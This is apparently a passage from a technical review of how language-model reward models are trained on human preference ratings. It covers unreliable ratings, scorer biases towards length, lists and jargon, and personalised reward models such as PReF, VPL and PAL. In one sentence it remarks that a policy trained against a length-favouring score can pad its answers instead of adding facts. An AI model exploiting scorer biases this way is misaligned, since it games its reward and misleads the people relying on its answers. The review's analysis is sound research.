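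The age of the models may also matter because some were much worse than others, and a few answers simply repeated the question. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings within conversations. Pooled data captures this kind of difference well because almost everyone dislikes a broken answer. If all four answers had been competent, personal taste might have decided more of the choices, and information about the person might have been more useful. PRISM cannot show whether that is true of current models.

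### Whether there is a preference to record

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether ratings reflect preferences at all. RLHF relies on three assumptions: that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the rating task captures it, and that combining many ratings reveals the truth. *Position* challenges the first two, drawing on about sixty years of research on surveys and decisions, while other critics have challenged the third.

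Its argument begins with the finding that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that looked random. Survey researchers call these responses *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant. Someone paid to compare two answers about tax law may also choose one without having an opinion.

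People often construct a preference when someone asks for it. They react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. They may also choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher number when asked to rate both, so ratings and pairwise choices may not be interchangeable. A constructed preference still draws on things the person cares about, but which of those things count may depend on what the person happened to notice.

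Raters may also understand the question differently. "Helpful" could mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should check whether ratings measure preferences before deciding how to combine them.

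The last premise is a problem mainly for a score that pools everyone's ratings. If the immunologist calls an answer helpful when it teaches her something, and the beginner calls one helpful when it calms him down, their ratings record what each wants from an answer. A personalised reward model should learn that difference. The difference becomes an error if the developer asked both to judge one specific thing, such as accuracy, or averages their ratings as if both had judged the same thing.

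Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many ratings probably rest on stable preferences, particularly when one response is clearly better than the other. Those ratings can help train a model to avoid nonsense. But ratings are most doubtful when the choice is between two sound answers of similar quality, and these pairs best distinguish a personal score from a generic one.

### How strong the evidence is

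Part of the paper's evidence comes from PRISM, where the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a correct explanation of whether one may bury a geocache (a container that hobbyists hide for others to find) at 89 and 15. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

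These cases show that large inconsistencies exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose to examine only inconsistent ratings. The classification also relied on judgement. The researchers called a case a non-attitude partly because they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about such content, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk ended up in that category.

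Some of the cases may have more ordinary explanations. Several include a score of exactly 50, and Kirk and colleagues report a spike in the ratings at 50 from people who did not move the slider. After the opening turn, PRISM also showed participants two answers from the same model at once, and these could occasionally have been identical. A person who rated one and ignored the other would then look very inconsistent. The value of an answer's information may also have really fallen between ratings, because someone who reads the geocaching answer twice learns nothing the second time.

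The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure is probably misleading. A check in the appendix counts about 44,000 similar pairs, whereas the main analysis has only 683. Pairing up the different models' answers to each opening message would give a total close to 44,000, with up to six pairs in each of about 8,000 conversations. If those are the pairs behind the 56.4%, the raters were giving different scores to different answers, as they were supposed to.

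For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of these requests that they judged to differ only in wording, and found that 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. This is better evidence of sensitivity to wording than the PRISM cases, although three pairs are very few.

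They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew groups of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the group scored it above 50. The details suggest a smaller effect. Of the 150 requests, verdicts changed for 17 (11.3%) when the groups came only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to combine both comparisons.

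The paper's method for identifying inconsistent raters also has a problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary among requests on the same theme with how much they vary within random sets of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater who distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones would tend to look less consistent than one who rates them all 80. The more consistent half of raters rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average, but this could just as easily be because they distinguished less between requests as because their preferences were more genuine.

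Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same data more favourably. They found that adapting models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of those raters' harm ratings, which would be impossible if the differences between people were pure noise. But some of the improvement could come from learning that a person tends to give high or low ratings, which would reveal little about their values.

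The harm ratings support the general claim that wording can change people's judgements. But none of them concern the quality of an answer, so they don't show how often wording changes people's judgements of an explanation or a piece of advice.

### What more data would cure

Collecting more ratings would fix some of these faults but only measure others more precisely. Carelessness is the easiest to deal with. If 80% of attentive raters prefer the technical vaccine answer, but 30% of all raters click at random, the technical answer will win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of comparisons. With enough ratings of this kind, the reward model will rank the answers correctly, but the gap between their scores will settle at about 0.9 when it should be about 1.4.

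Non-attitudes distort ratings more when people without a preference fall back on the same habit. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference and pick the longer answer, while two thirds of the other 60% prefer the shorter one. The longer answer wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 60% of comparisons, even though most people with a preference favour the shorter one. Collecting a million more ratings would make the developer more confident in this misleading result.

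Repeated questions can help identify such raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each rater's items repeats. They acknowledge that developers can use repeats to decide which ratings to discard, but not to recover a preference that never existed. Repeats would also miss anyone who reliably picks the longer answer. An informative answer loses value once the reader knows its contents, so a lower rating on the second reading is weak evidence that the first rating was meaningless.

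When people construct their preferences while rating answers, varying the conditions matters more than collecting more ratings. If everyone sees the answers in the same order and under the same instructions, more data will reproduce whatever bias that setup creates. Changing the order, wording and occasion would show which judgements stay the same. Someone who picks the same answer in 75% of these variations plausibly has a weak preference for it, and a reward model can reasonably learn from that preference.

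People mean different things by "helpful", so each person needs to give more ratings. Adding raters would only blend more meanings into the average. The number of ratings needed could be large. In their simulations, Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two halves of about three and estimated the person's weight on length from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.044. A standard formula relating reliability to test length implies that it would take roughly 65 conversations to raise this to 0.5. Few people would rate that many sets of answers for a researcher, although a regular user of an assistant might have 65 conversations in a month. Asking people directly whether they want shorter answers would be much quicker, but it only works for features someone has thought to ask about.

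Collecting more ratings from beginners doesn't help with facts that none of them know, such as the allergy warning that the plain vaccine answer might omit.

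## What general reward models favour in an informative answer

A general reward model scores an answer without information about who will read it. Training pushes it to reward any feature that distinguished the answers raters chose from the ones they rejected, whether or not the raters cared about that feature. Some of these features make an answer more useful to nearly everyone, while others just often appear in good answers.

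### How a correlated feature becomes part of the score

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a reward model whose only input was whether each answer used a list would fit these choices best by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. Raters had chosen the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, which would give jargon a bonus of about 0.18 by the same calculation.

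The size of the bonus doesn't depend on why raters chose the lists. They may have found lists easier to read, or the models that wrote lists may also have given better answers. A real scorer scores the whole text, so it can partly separate these explanations, but only if its training data contain enough good answers in prose and bad answers in lists.

Even a small bonus matters, because developers use scores to choose between answers. Suppose a policy writes two equally good answers, one as a list and one as prose. A scorer with a list bonus will pick the list every time, although raters picked the other answer in about a third of such cases. The jargon bonus would have the same effect, even though raters were almost evenly split on jargon.

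### Isolating a feature with controlled rewrites

Longer answers usually contain more facts, so ordinary answers make it hard to tell whether a reward model favours length or information. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made pairs of answers that should differ in only one feature. A language model first rewrote an answer to add a feature such as jargon. Rewriting can also change tone or polish, so the model then rewrote the result to remove the jargon. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other and left out the original, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both.

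They did this for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the scorer favoured the version with the feature in pair $i$, and 0 if it didn't. Let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of the people. Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |s_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the scorer favours the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from people's. Both measures are needed because a scorer could favour longer answers exactly as often as people do, but on different questions.

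Four reward models trained on the Skywork data favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people favoured it in 33.7%. The models favoured jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people favoured it in 20.9%. The models also favoured the vague version in about 61% of pairs. They favoured lists even more, in 89.5% of pairs, but people also favoured them strongly, and miscalibration was lowest for this feature. Averaged over all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs.

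The reward models and people disagreed about jargon in more than half of the pairs. Unrelated choices with the same overall rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting where people would welcome technical terms.

One instruction was to add jargon to suit a technically proficient audience, and the other was to remove it so that a non-expert could easily understand the text. This is very close to the choice between the technical and plain vaccine answers. However, the judges were crowdworkers in Britain and the United States, mostly people like the beginner. An immunologist might often have agreed with the reward models.

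The vagueness test has the opposite problem. Its questions were about research on language technology, and three of the paper's authors judged the answers. One version of each answer touched briefly on many aspects of the topic, and the other went deeper into a single aspect. Experts are good at noticing when an answer lacks substance, but they are less likely than newcomers to want an overview. These judges had also decided in advance that favouring the vague version would be a clear flaw.

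### Repairing the score with more pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with extra training data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The new pairs taught the reward models to prefer the chosen answer even though it lacked the feature. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them.

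| Feature | Change in skew, percentage points | Change in miscalibration, percentage points | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the reward models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Calibration clearly improved for vagueness and jargon. The repaired models favoured the longer answer much less often, but their choices on length still differed from people's nearly as much as before. Their general preference for length had weakened, but they did not clearly get better at identifying which questions call for a longer answer.

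This is partly because the answer with the feature loses in every rewritten pair, so the pairs can't show a scorer when jargon or length is appropriate. The repair brings the score closer to what most people prefer, which is an improvement if one score has to serve everybody. But it probably makes the score worse for the immunologist, who is in the minority.

### Scorers that penalise long answers

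Training against a bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming more or less correct. One was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four were newer, and their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Each problem had a wrong solution averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model ranked the correct solution above the wrong one.

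| Scorer | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose correct solution, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

When the right and wrong solutions were about equally long, DeBERTa did no better than chance. It reached 83.7% on the verbose ones only because the correct solution was longer. All four newer scorers were biased towards shorter solutions. Someone might reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, but these scorers sometimes ranked a wrong solution above a correct one because the correct one was longer.

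The repair in the last column needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, and computes the score from it. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $p$ that roughly stands for verbosity. They then removed it from every answer:

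$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This closed most of the gap for three of the newer scorers and left their accuracy on concise solutions almost unchanged. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to chance because it had relied only on length. The researchers could not use the same technique to remove the effect of agreement with the user's own suggestions without losing useful signal.

A language model wrote the padding and may have added mistakes, which the scorers would have been right to penalise. The test also measures only correctness, not whether a reader can follow the solution. A pupil who couldn't follow the 171-word solution might need the 477-word one.

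Fein and colleagues also found a bias against hedging. The scorers ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They also tended to score a wrong answer lower with the hedge than without it, even though the hedge would help a reader decide how far to rely on that answer. The repair removed nearly all of the penalty for hedging correct answers.

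### Padding and completeness in LLM judges

LLM judges also differ in whether they favour longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them 50 pairs, each made up of a short answer (64 words on average) and an expansion (178 words on average) that added elaboration but no new facts. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured the padded answers, GPT-4o (−0.04) was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) leaned towards the shorter ones.

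That last preference is slight, since −0.12 amounts to a margin of six verdicts in 50. But when Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step and score several criteria before deciding, Claude's figure rose to +0.14 and GPT-4o's to +0.28. A developer could unintentionally introduce a preference for length by writing a more careful prompt.

Soumik also made 25 pairs from a full answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the full answer in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that simply preferred longer answers would have done the same, so this is little evidence that Llama or the Gemini models can recognise an incomplete answer. But GPT-4o and Claude had shown no preference for padded answers, so their choices here suggest that they can.

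Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the judges strongly favoured answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, whereas two human readers, one of them Soumik, chose it 57% of the time. The two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, as one might expect if formatting is a matter of taste. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the reversal among reward models is a reason not to assume that newer judges lean the same way.

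### What scorers memorise from their training data

A preference for length is at least a general rule. Scorers also pick up facts about how a particular dataset came to exist. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of users, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 copies and absent for the other five. They then calculated

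$$\text{memorisation} = E[P(\text{actual choice}) \mid \text{seen}] - E[P(\text{actual choice}) \mid \text{unseen}]$$

If a scorer usually gets a comparison right whether or not it was trained on it, a general rule covers that comparison. A large difference between the two cases means that the scorer gets the comparison right only after training on it.

In PRISM, the most important feature was which of the 21 models had written each answer. The scorers never received the models' names, so they must have recognised the models by their style. This shortcut works well within PRISM, where some models were much better than others, but it would be useless or misleading for comparing answers from models the scorer had never encountered.

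In the other dataset, Community, all four answers at each turn come from the same model, which rules out this shortcut. There the scorers did markedly worse on unseen comparisons from people with no more than secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so Verhoeven and colleagues treat the pattern as an artefact of how the data were collected. They found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or choice of topics. But the group may have wanted different answers, in which case the scorers failed to learn their preferences, which is a more serious fault than memorising an artefact.

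In both datasets, the scorers applied a preference for length too often. They tended to favour the longer or more complex answer on unseen comparisons, and they had to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, the comparisons they memorised most were typically ones where someone had chosen a brief answer, sometimes a single word. The scorers learned these choices case by case, without learning when a brief answer is better.

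The study describes associations and doesn't establish why the scorers behave this way. Each comparison also had only five copies that had not seen it, so the estimates are noisy. Still, the result fits the rewriting experiment, where the reward models learned how often people like a feature more easily than they learned when people like it.

### Whether readers want the longer answer

The strongest defence of these reward models is that people usually want fuller answers, so a score that rewards length and detail fairly summarises their preferences. PRISM's participants rated longer answers to their own questions more highly, and crowdworkers favoured lists as much as the reward models' scores did.

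*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of explanations for film recommendations from 216 people and 14 language models. The number of words in an explanation had a correlation of 0.46 with the people's ratings and 0.51 with the models', which suggests that the models favoured longer explanations about as much as people did. Both groups also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read.

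But the same study shows how poorly such ratings can measure information. The shortest type of explanation gave, in about one sentence, the actual link that had led the system to recommend the film, such as a shared genre. People gave it the lowest average rating, 3.12 out of 5. Their favourite type, at 3.63, was written by a model that was told nothing about the viewer's history or how the system worked, so it made up viewing histories and tastes. The language models' ratings showed the same preference more strongly, averaging 2.61 for the factual explanations and 3.55 for the invented ones.

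Participants rated recommendations for an imagined evening, based on somebody else's viewing history. As Wardatzky and colleagues note, a real viewer might notice an invented history more easily. The factual explanations were also much shorter than the rest, so the correlation with length may partly reflect that people disliked this one type. Even with these caveats, length is not a reliable measure of quality, because a longer explanation can raise a rating by sounding better informed, even if everything it adds is false.

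In the rewriting experiment, people favoured the longer version in only a third of pairs when the extra words added little. In PRISM, where the answers were very short, extra words were more likely to be useful. These findings are compatible if people want completeness and use length as a sign of it when they can't check the content. The defence then holds for completeness, but it holds for length only as long as longer answers are more complete. That is likely to stop being true once a policy trains on the score, because adding words is easier than adding useful facts.

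What counts as a complete answer also depends on the reader, as the two vaccine answers show. A scorer that has learned what makes answers complete on average will therefore be wrong most often for people with unusual needs.

### Scoring information directly

Some researchers avoid these problems by defining the score in terms of information instead of fitting it to people's choices. *PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents, which are language models that answer a question in many steps by searching the web and reading pages. Its scorer rates each step by how much the step improves the agent's chance of reaching the correct final answer.

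To produce training data, they let the agent finish the task $M$ times from a given point and recorded the share of attempts, $m_t$, that ended in the correct answer. The score for step $t$ is

$$g_t = (m_t - m_{t-1}) \times \frac{M}{2}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed before a search and five of eight succeed after it, the search scores (0.625 − 0.25) × 4 = 1.5. A search that sends the agent in the wrong direction gets a negative score. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to predict these scores, had an agent propose four next steps each time, and kept the one with the highest predicted score. One agent's average accuracy across three benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 38.8%, and a stronger agent's rose from 62.9% to 66.8%.

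This comes much closer to the value of information than a rating does, because a step earns credit only for what it helps to achieve. In effect, it measures the value to someone who gains one unit if the final answer matches the answer key and nothing otherwise. The key is the same for every user, and the formula leaves out how much a correct answer is worth to the person asking, how long they are willing to wait, and whether an approximate answer would do. The question about mRNA vaccines has no single key, because the immunologist and the beginner need different answers.

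The trained scorer can also favour steps that seem informative over more valuable ones. On one benchmark, accuracy rose as the number of candidate steps grew from one to eight, but fell at sixteen. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to steps that only appeared to resolve uncertainty. With more candidates, the scorer more often picked a promising search over a step that already gave the right answer, and the agent kept exploring until it ran out of steps.

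FLIP, the method that Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, propose, needs no answer key. A language model reads only the answer and guesses the question or instruction that produced it. If $x$ is the real question and $x'$ the guess, then

$$r(x, y) = F_1(x, x') = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of words in the guess that also occur in the real question, and $R$ is the share of words in the real question that also occur in the guess. An answer that wanders off the topic leads to a wrong guess and scores poorly.

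Wang and colleagues tested FLIP with 13 small language models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench in which the scorer must pick the best of four answers. FLIP picked correctly 34.5% of the time on average, while the same models did worse than guessing when they judged the answers directly. Most of the advantage came from questions about whether an answer stays on topic, where FLIP reached 59.6%. On factual accuracy it reached only 27.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It worked better on long answers, which give the model more text from which to infer the question. Copying the question into an answer can raise its score, but FLIP still did better than direct judging when the researchers added a paraphrase of the question to a bad answer.

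The user affects this score only through the words of the question. Suppose the question is "How does an mRNA vaccine work" and the technical answer leads to the guess "Explain how an mRNA vaccine works at the molecular level". The guess shares four exact words with the question and scores 0.50. The plain answer might lead to "Explain simply how an mRNA vaccine works and what side effects to expect", which scores 0.42. The technical answer scores higher for both readers, and the sentence about a sore arm, which the beginner most needed, lowers the plain answer's score.

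If the beginner had written "How does an mRNA vaccine work and what side effects should I expect", the plain answer would win by 0.69 to 0.35. If the plain answer also included the allergy warning, and the guess therefore gained the words "and who should avoid it", the answer's score for the original question would drop from 0.42 to 0.33. The warning would count against the answer unless the beginner asked about allergies, which he doesn't know to do.

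## From one score for everyone to a score for each person

Suppose 60% of the people asking a question are beginners and 40% are experts. An assistant can answer with a long explanation or a short one. The long one is worth 2 units more than the short one to a beginner, but 6 units less to an expert, because she has to search it for the one line she needs. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, with these differences as the score gaps, beginners pick the long explanation 88% of the time and experts pick it 0.25% of the time.

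A developer who pools these choices finds that the long explanation wins about 53% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.0025). The shared score that best fits this rate puts the long explanation ahead by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Yet readers who get it lose 1.2 units on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6). Neither group contains the nearly indifferent readers that a gap of 0.12 would imply.

The pooled score also barely changes with how much the experts lose. They already reject the long explanation almost every time, so if they lost 600 units from it instead of 6, the gap would only fall to 0.11. An assistant that could tell the groups apart would give each the better answer. Readers would gain an average of 1.2 units more than if the assistant always gave the short explanation, and 2.4 more than if it followed the pooled score.

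The pooled rate is also less accurate for the smaller group. At 53%, it is 35 points away from the beginners' real rate and 53 points away from the experts'. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that the minority's error is larger whenever the two groups disagree, and that it grows with the size of the majority. If 90% of readers were beginners, the pooled rate would be 79%, almost 79 points away from the experts' real rate.

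The problem is slightly less severe in real data than in the example, where everybody asks the same question. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that different people tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled preferences can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question usually like. It still can't distinguish between two people who type the same words.

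### Hidden context and Borda counting

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies a general version of this problem. It defines hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes the reader's expertise in the example above, a rater's lapses of judgement, and the instructions that a particular batch of raters received.

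Their example is an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, but students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal.

The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry score fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule that comes from voting theory. Among $n$ possible answers, the Borda count of answer $a$ is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer:

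$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

With only two answers, this is just the share of raters who choose each. With three, the result can be odd. Suppose the assistant also writes a clumsy copy of the short explanation, and people now always choose the answer they prefer. Beginners rank the long explanation first, then the short one, then the copy. Experts rank the short one first, then the copy, then the long one.

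The long explanation beats each of the other two 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.60. The short one beats the long one 40% of the time and the copy every time, so its count is 0.70. The short explanation now scores higher, although 60% of readers still prefer the long one. That happens to suit the average reader, but only by luck, because the order of two answers depends on which other answers the developer showed the raters.

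Borda counting also lets people gain by lying about their preferences. If the beginners pretended to prefer the clumsy copy to the short explanation, the short explanation's count would drop to 0.40 and the long one would win again.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a scorer that can give any answer any score. A real reward model is trained on few answers to each prompt and has to generalise, so it will match Borda counting only approximately.

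Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted score ranks answers by their average value if the hidden differences act like the same kind of random noise on every answer. Passing moods might come close to meeting this condition, but expertise doesn't, because it changes the value of long, technical answers much more than that of short ones.

They also prove that no method can always recover the average from pooled comparisons, however many there are. In their model, people pick whichever answer is worth more to them, so an expert who loses 6 units gives the same response as one who loses half a unit. The comparisons used to fit a score therefore don't record how much is at stake for each person.

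### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to learn a distribution of scores for each answer in place of a single number. One version gives each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicts choices with

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives each answer a probability for every point on a fixed scale of scores. In both, the spread stands for hidden context and not for a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as ratings accumulate.

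Developers can use the spread to find out how much their data leaves unexplained. The paper measures the share of variation in scores that the text accounts for. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings alone, but 0.53 for the two together. The method detected a conflict between the two sets of instructions without labels showing which set each rater had followed.

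A developer can also be cautious and score each answer near the bottom of its distribution. This would protect the experts if the method attributed the spread to the long explanation. But the formula contains only the sum of the two variances, so showing which answer divides people requires comparisons with other answers, not just a single pair. The same caution might leave out the Pell Grant or keep it in, depending on whether the method attributed the spread to the answer that mentions it or the one that doesn't.

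A spread of scores indicates that readers differ but doesn't identify who is reading, so it can't be used to give the long explanation to the beginners. To do that, the scorer needs the user, $u$, as another input, which changes $r(x, y)$ to $r(x, y, u)$.

The most direct way to give each person their own score is to train a separate reward model for each of them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes this method in its comparison. Because the method assumes nothing about how people resemble one another, it can't use one person's data to learn about another. Training a reward model typically takes thousands of comparisons, and a new user has made none. Putting a user's ID number in front of the prompt lets everyone share one model, but the model has no information about a new ID. The designs that follow are all meant to learn what people have in common,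 so that each new user has to supply only a little data.

### A personal mix of shared scorers

One way to share is to learn a handful of scorers for everybody and give each person their own weights:

$$r_u(x, y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

Here $\phi(x, y)$ is a short list of scores for the answer and $w_u$ is the user's list of weights. Suppose two shared scorers roughly track depth and plainness. The technical vaccine answer gets (3, 0) and the plain one gets (1, 2). With an immunologist's weights of (0.9, 0.1), the answers total 2.7 and 1.1. With a beginner's weights of (0.2, 0.8), they total 0.6 and 1.8. The formula predicts that the immunologist will pick the technical answer 83% of the time and the beginner will pick the plain one 77% of the time.

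Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call their version PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. A neural network learns the shared scorers and everyone's weights at the same time, from comparisons labelled with who made them. For a new user, PReF keeps the shared scorers fixed and estimates only that person's weights, using ordinary logistic regression.

PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. After the user makes each choice, it works out which weights are still plausible, then looks for a pair of answers for which those weights give the most different predictions. A beginner's choice between two equally deep and equally plain answers would reveal little about his weights.

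LoRe (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same basic formula but requires each person's weights to be at least zero and to add up to one. Each person's score is therefore a weighted average of the shared scorers, and no weight can reverse a scorer's ranking. If every shared scorer rewarded length, LoRe could not represent a user who prefers brevity. PReF could represent that user with a negative weight, but LoRe's training has to produce a scorer that favours brevity.

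Both methods assume that people differ in a few common ways. When each new user supplied 40 comparisons, using more than six shared scorers improved PReF's accuracy on PRISM only a little. This may be as much because 40 comparisons are too few as because people differ in only a few ways, since estimating more weights takes more data.

The shared scorers also don't have to mean anything. Replacing "depth" and "plainness" with their sum and their difference, and adjusting everyone's weights to match, leaves every prediction the same. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the scorers that PReF had learned, and it produced labels such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These resembled traits that the team had given to the simulated users in the training data, but with real raters there is no such list of traits to check the labels against.

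To learn how people differ, PReF also needs ratings of the same pair of answers from several people, which most datasets don't have. PRISM's participants each wrote their own questions, so a difference between two participants' ratings could come from their tastes or from what they asked. To get around this, Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play PRISM's participants and add 50 ratings per prompt.

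### Vectors and prototypes

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, a method that learns a person's preferences from their comparisons of answers. One network, the encoder, converts a few of the person's past choices into a list of numbers, $z$. A second network scores answers with $z$ as an extra input. Training adjusts both networks so that $z$ helps to predict the person's other choices, with a penalty that keeps each person's $z$ from straying too far from a common pattern.

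From a few comparisons by a new user, the encoder produces a range of plausible vectors for that user, with no further training. VPL, too, can then look for the comparisons that would narrow the range fastest. In simulated robot tasks, choosing comparisons this way reached the same performance with half as many.

VPL can represent more complicated differences between people than a set of weights can, because $z$ can change the score in any way the second network can learn. It assumes instead that new users resemble the people in the training data closely enough for the encoder to recognise the pattern in their choices.

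Comparisons show only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly, and Poddar and colleagues found that the method's scores for different people were on very different scales. They replaced each raw score with the probability that the person would prefer that answer to the others in the data. This puts everyone's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and is in effect each person's own Borda count. The new scores are fine for choosing an answer for one person, but they can't show that the expert loses three times what the beginner gains.

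Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, borrow an older idea from psychology, that each person has an ideal point and likes things better the closer they are to it. PAL learns a map on which similar answers lie near each other, and places each user somewhere on it:

$$r_u(x, y) = -\lVert f(x, y) - a_u \rVert^2$$

where $f(x, y)$ is the answer's position and $a_u$ the user's ideal. This suits preferences with a happy medium. Someone who wants about 200 words will be disappointed by 20 and by 2,000.

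PAL learns a few prototypes and represents each user's ideal point as a blend of them, so a new user only has to make enough comparisons to determine the proportions. If no blend of the prototypes fits a person well, their scores will be inaccurate however many comparisons they make.

This method is also close to a mix of shared scorers. Expanding the square gives $-\lVert f \rVert^2 + 2a_u \cdot f - \lVert a_u \rVert^2$. The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison, leaving a weighted sum of shared quantities with the user's ideal point as the weights. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the question, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula. In practice, these methods differ mostly in how they restrict and estimate the weights.

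### Tokens that stand for a user

P-DPO, the method of Li and colleagues, has no separate reward model. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy itself on people's comparisons. The score is implicit in the policy and is higher for answers that training has made more likely. It equals a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

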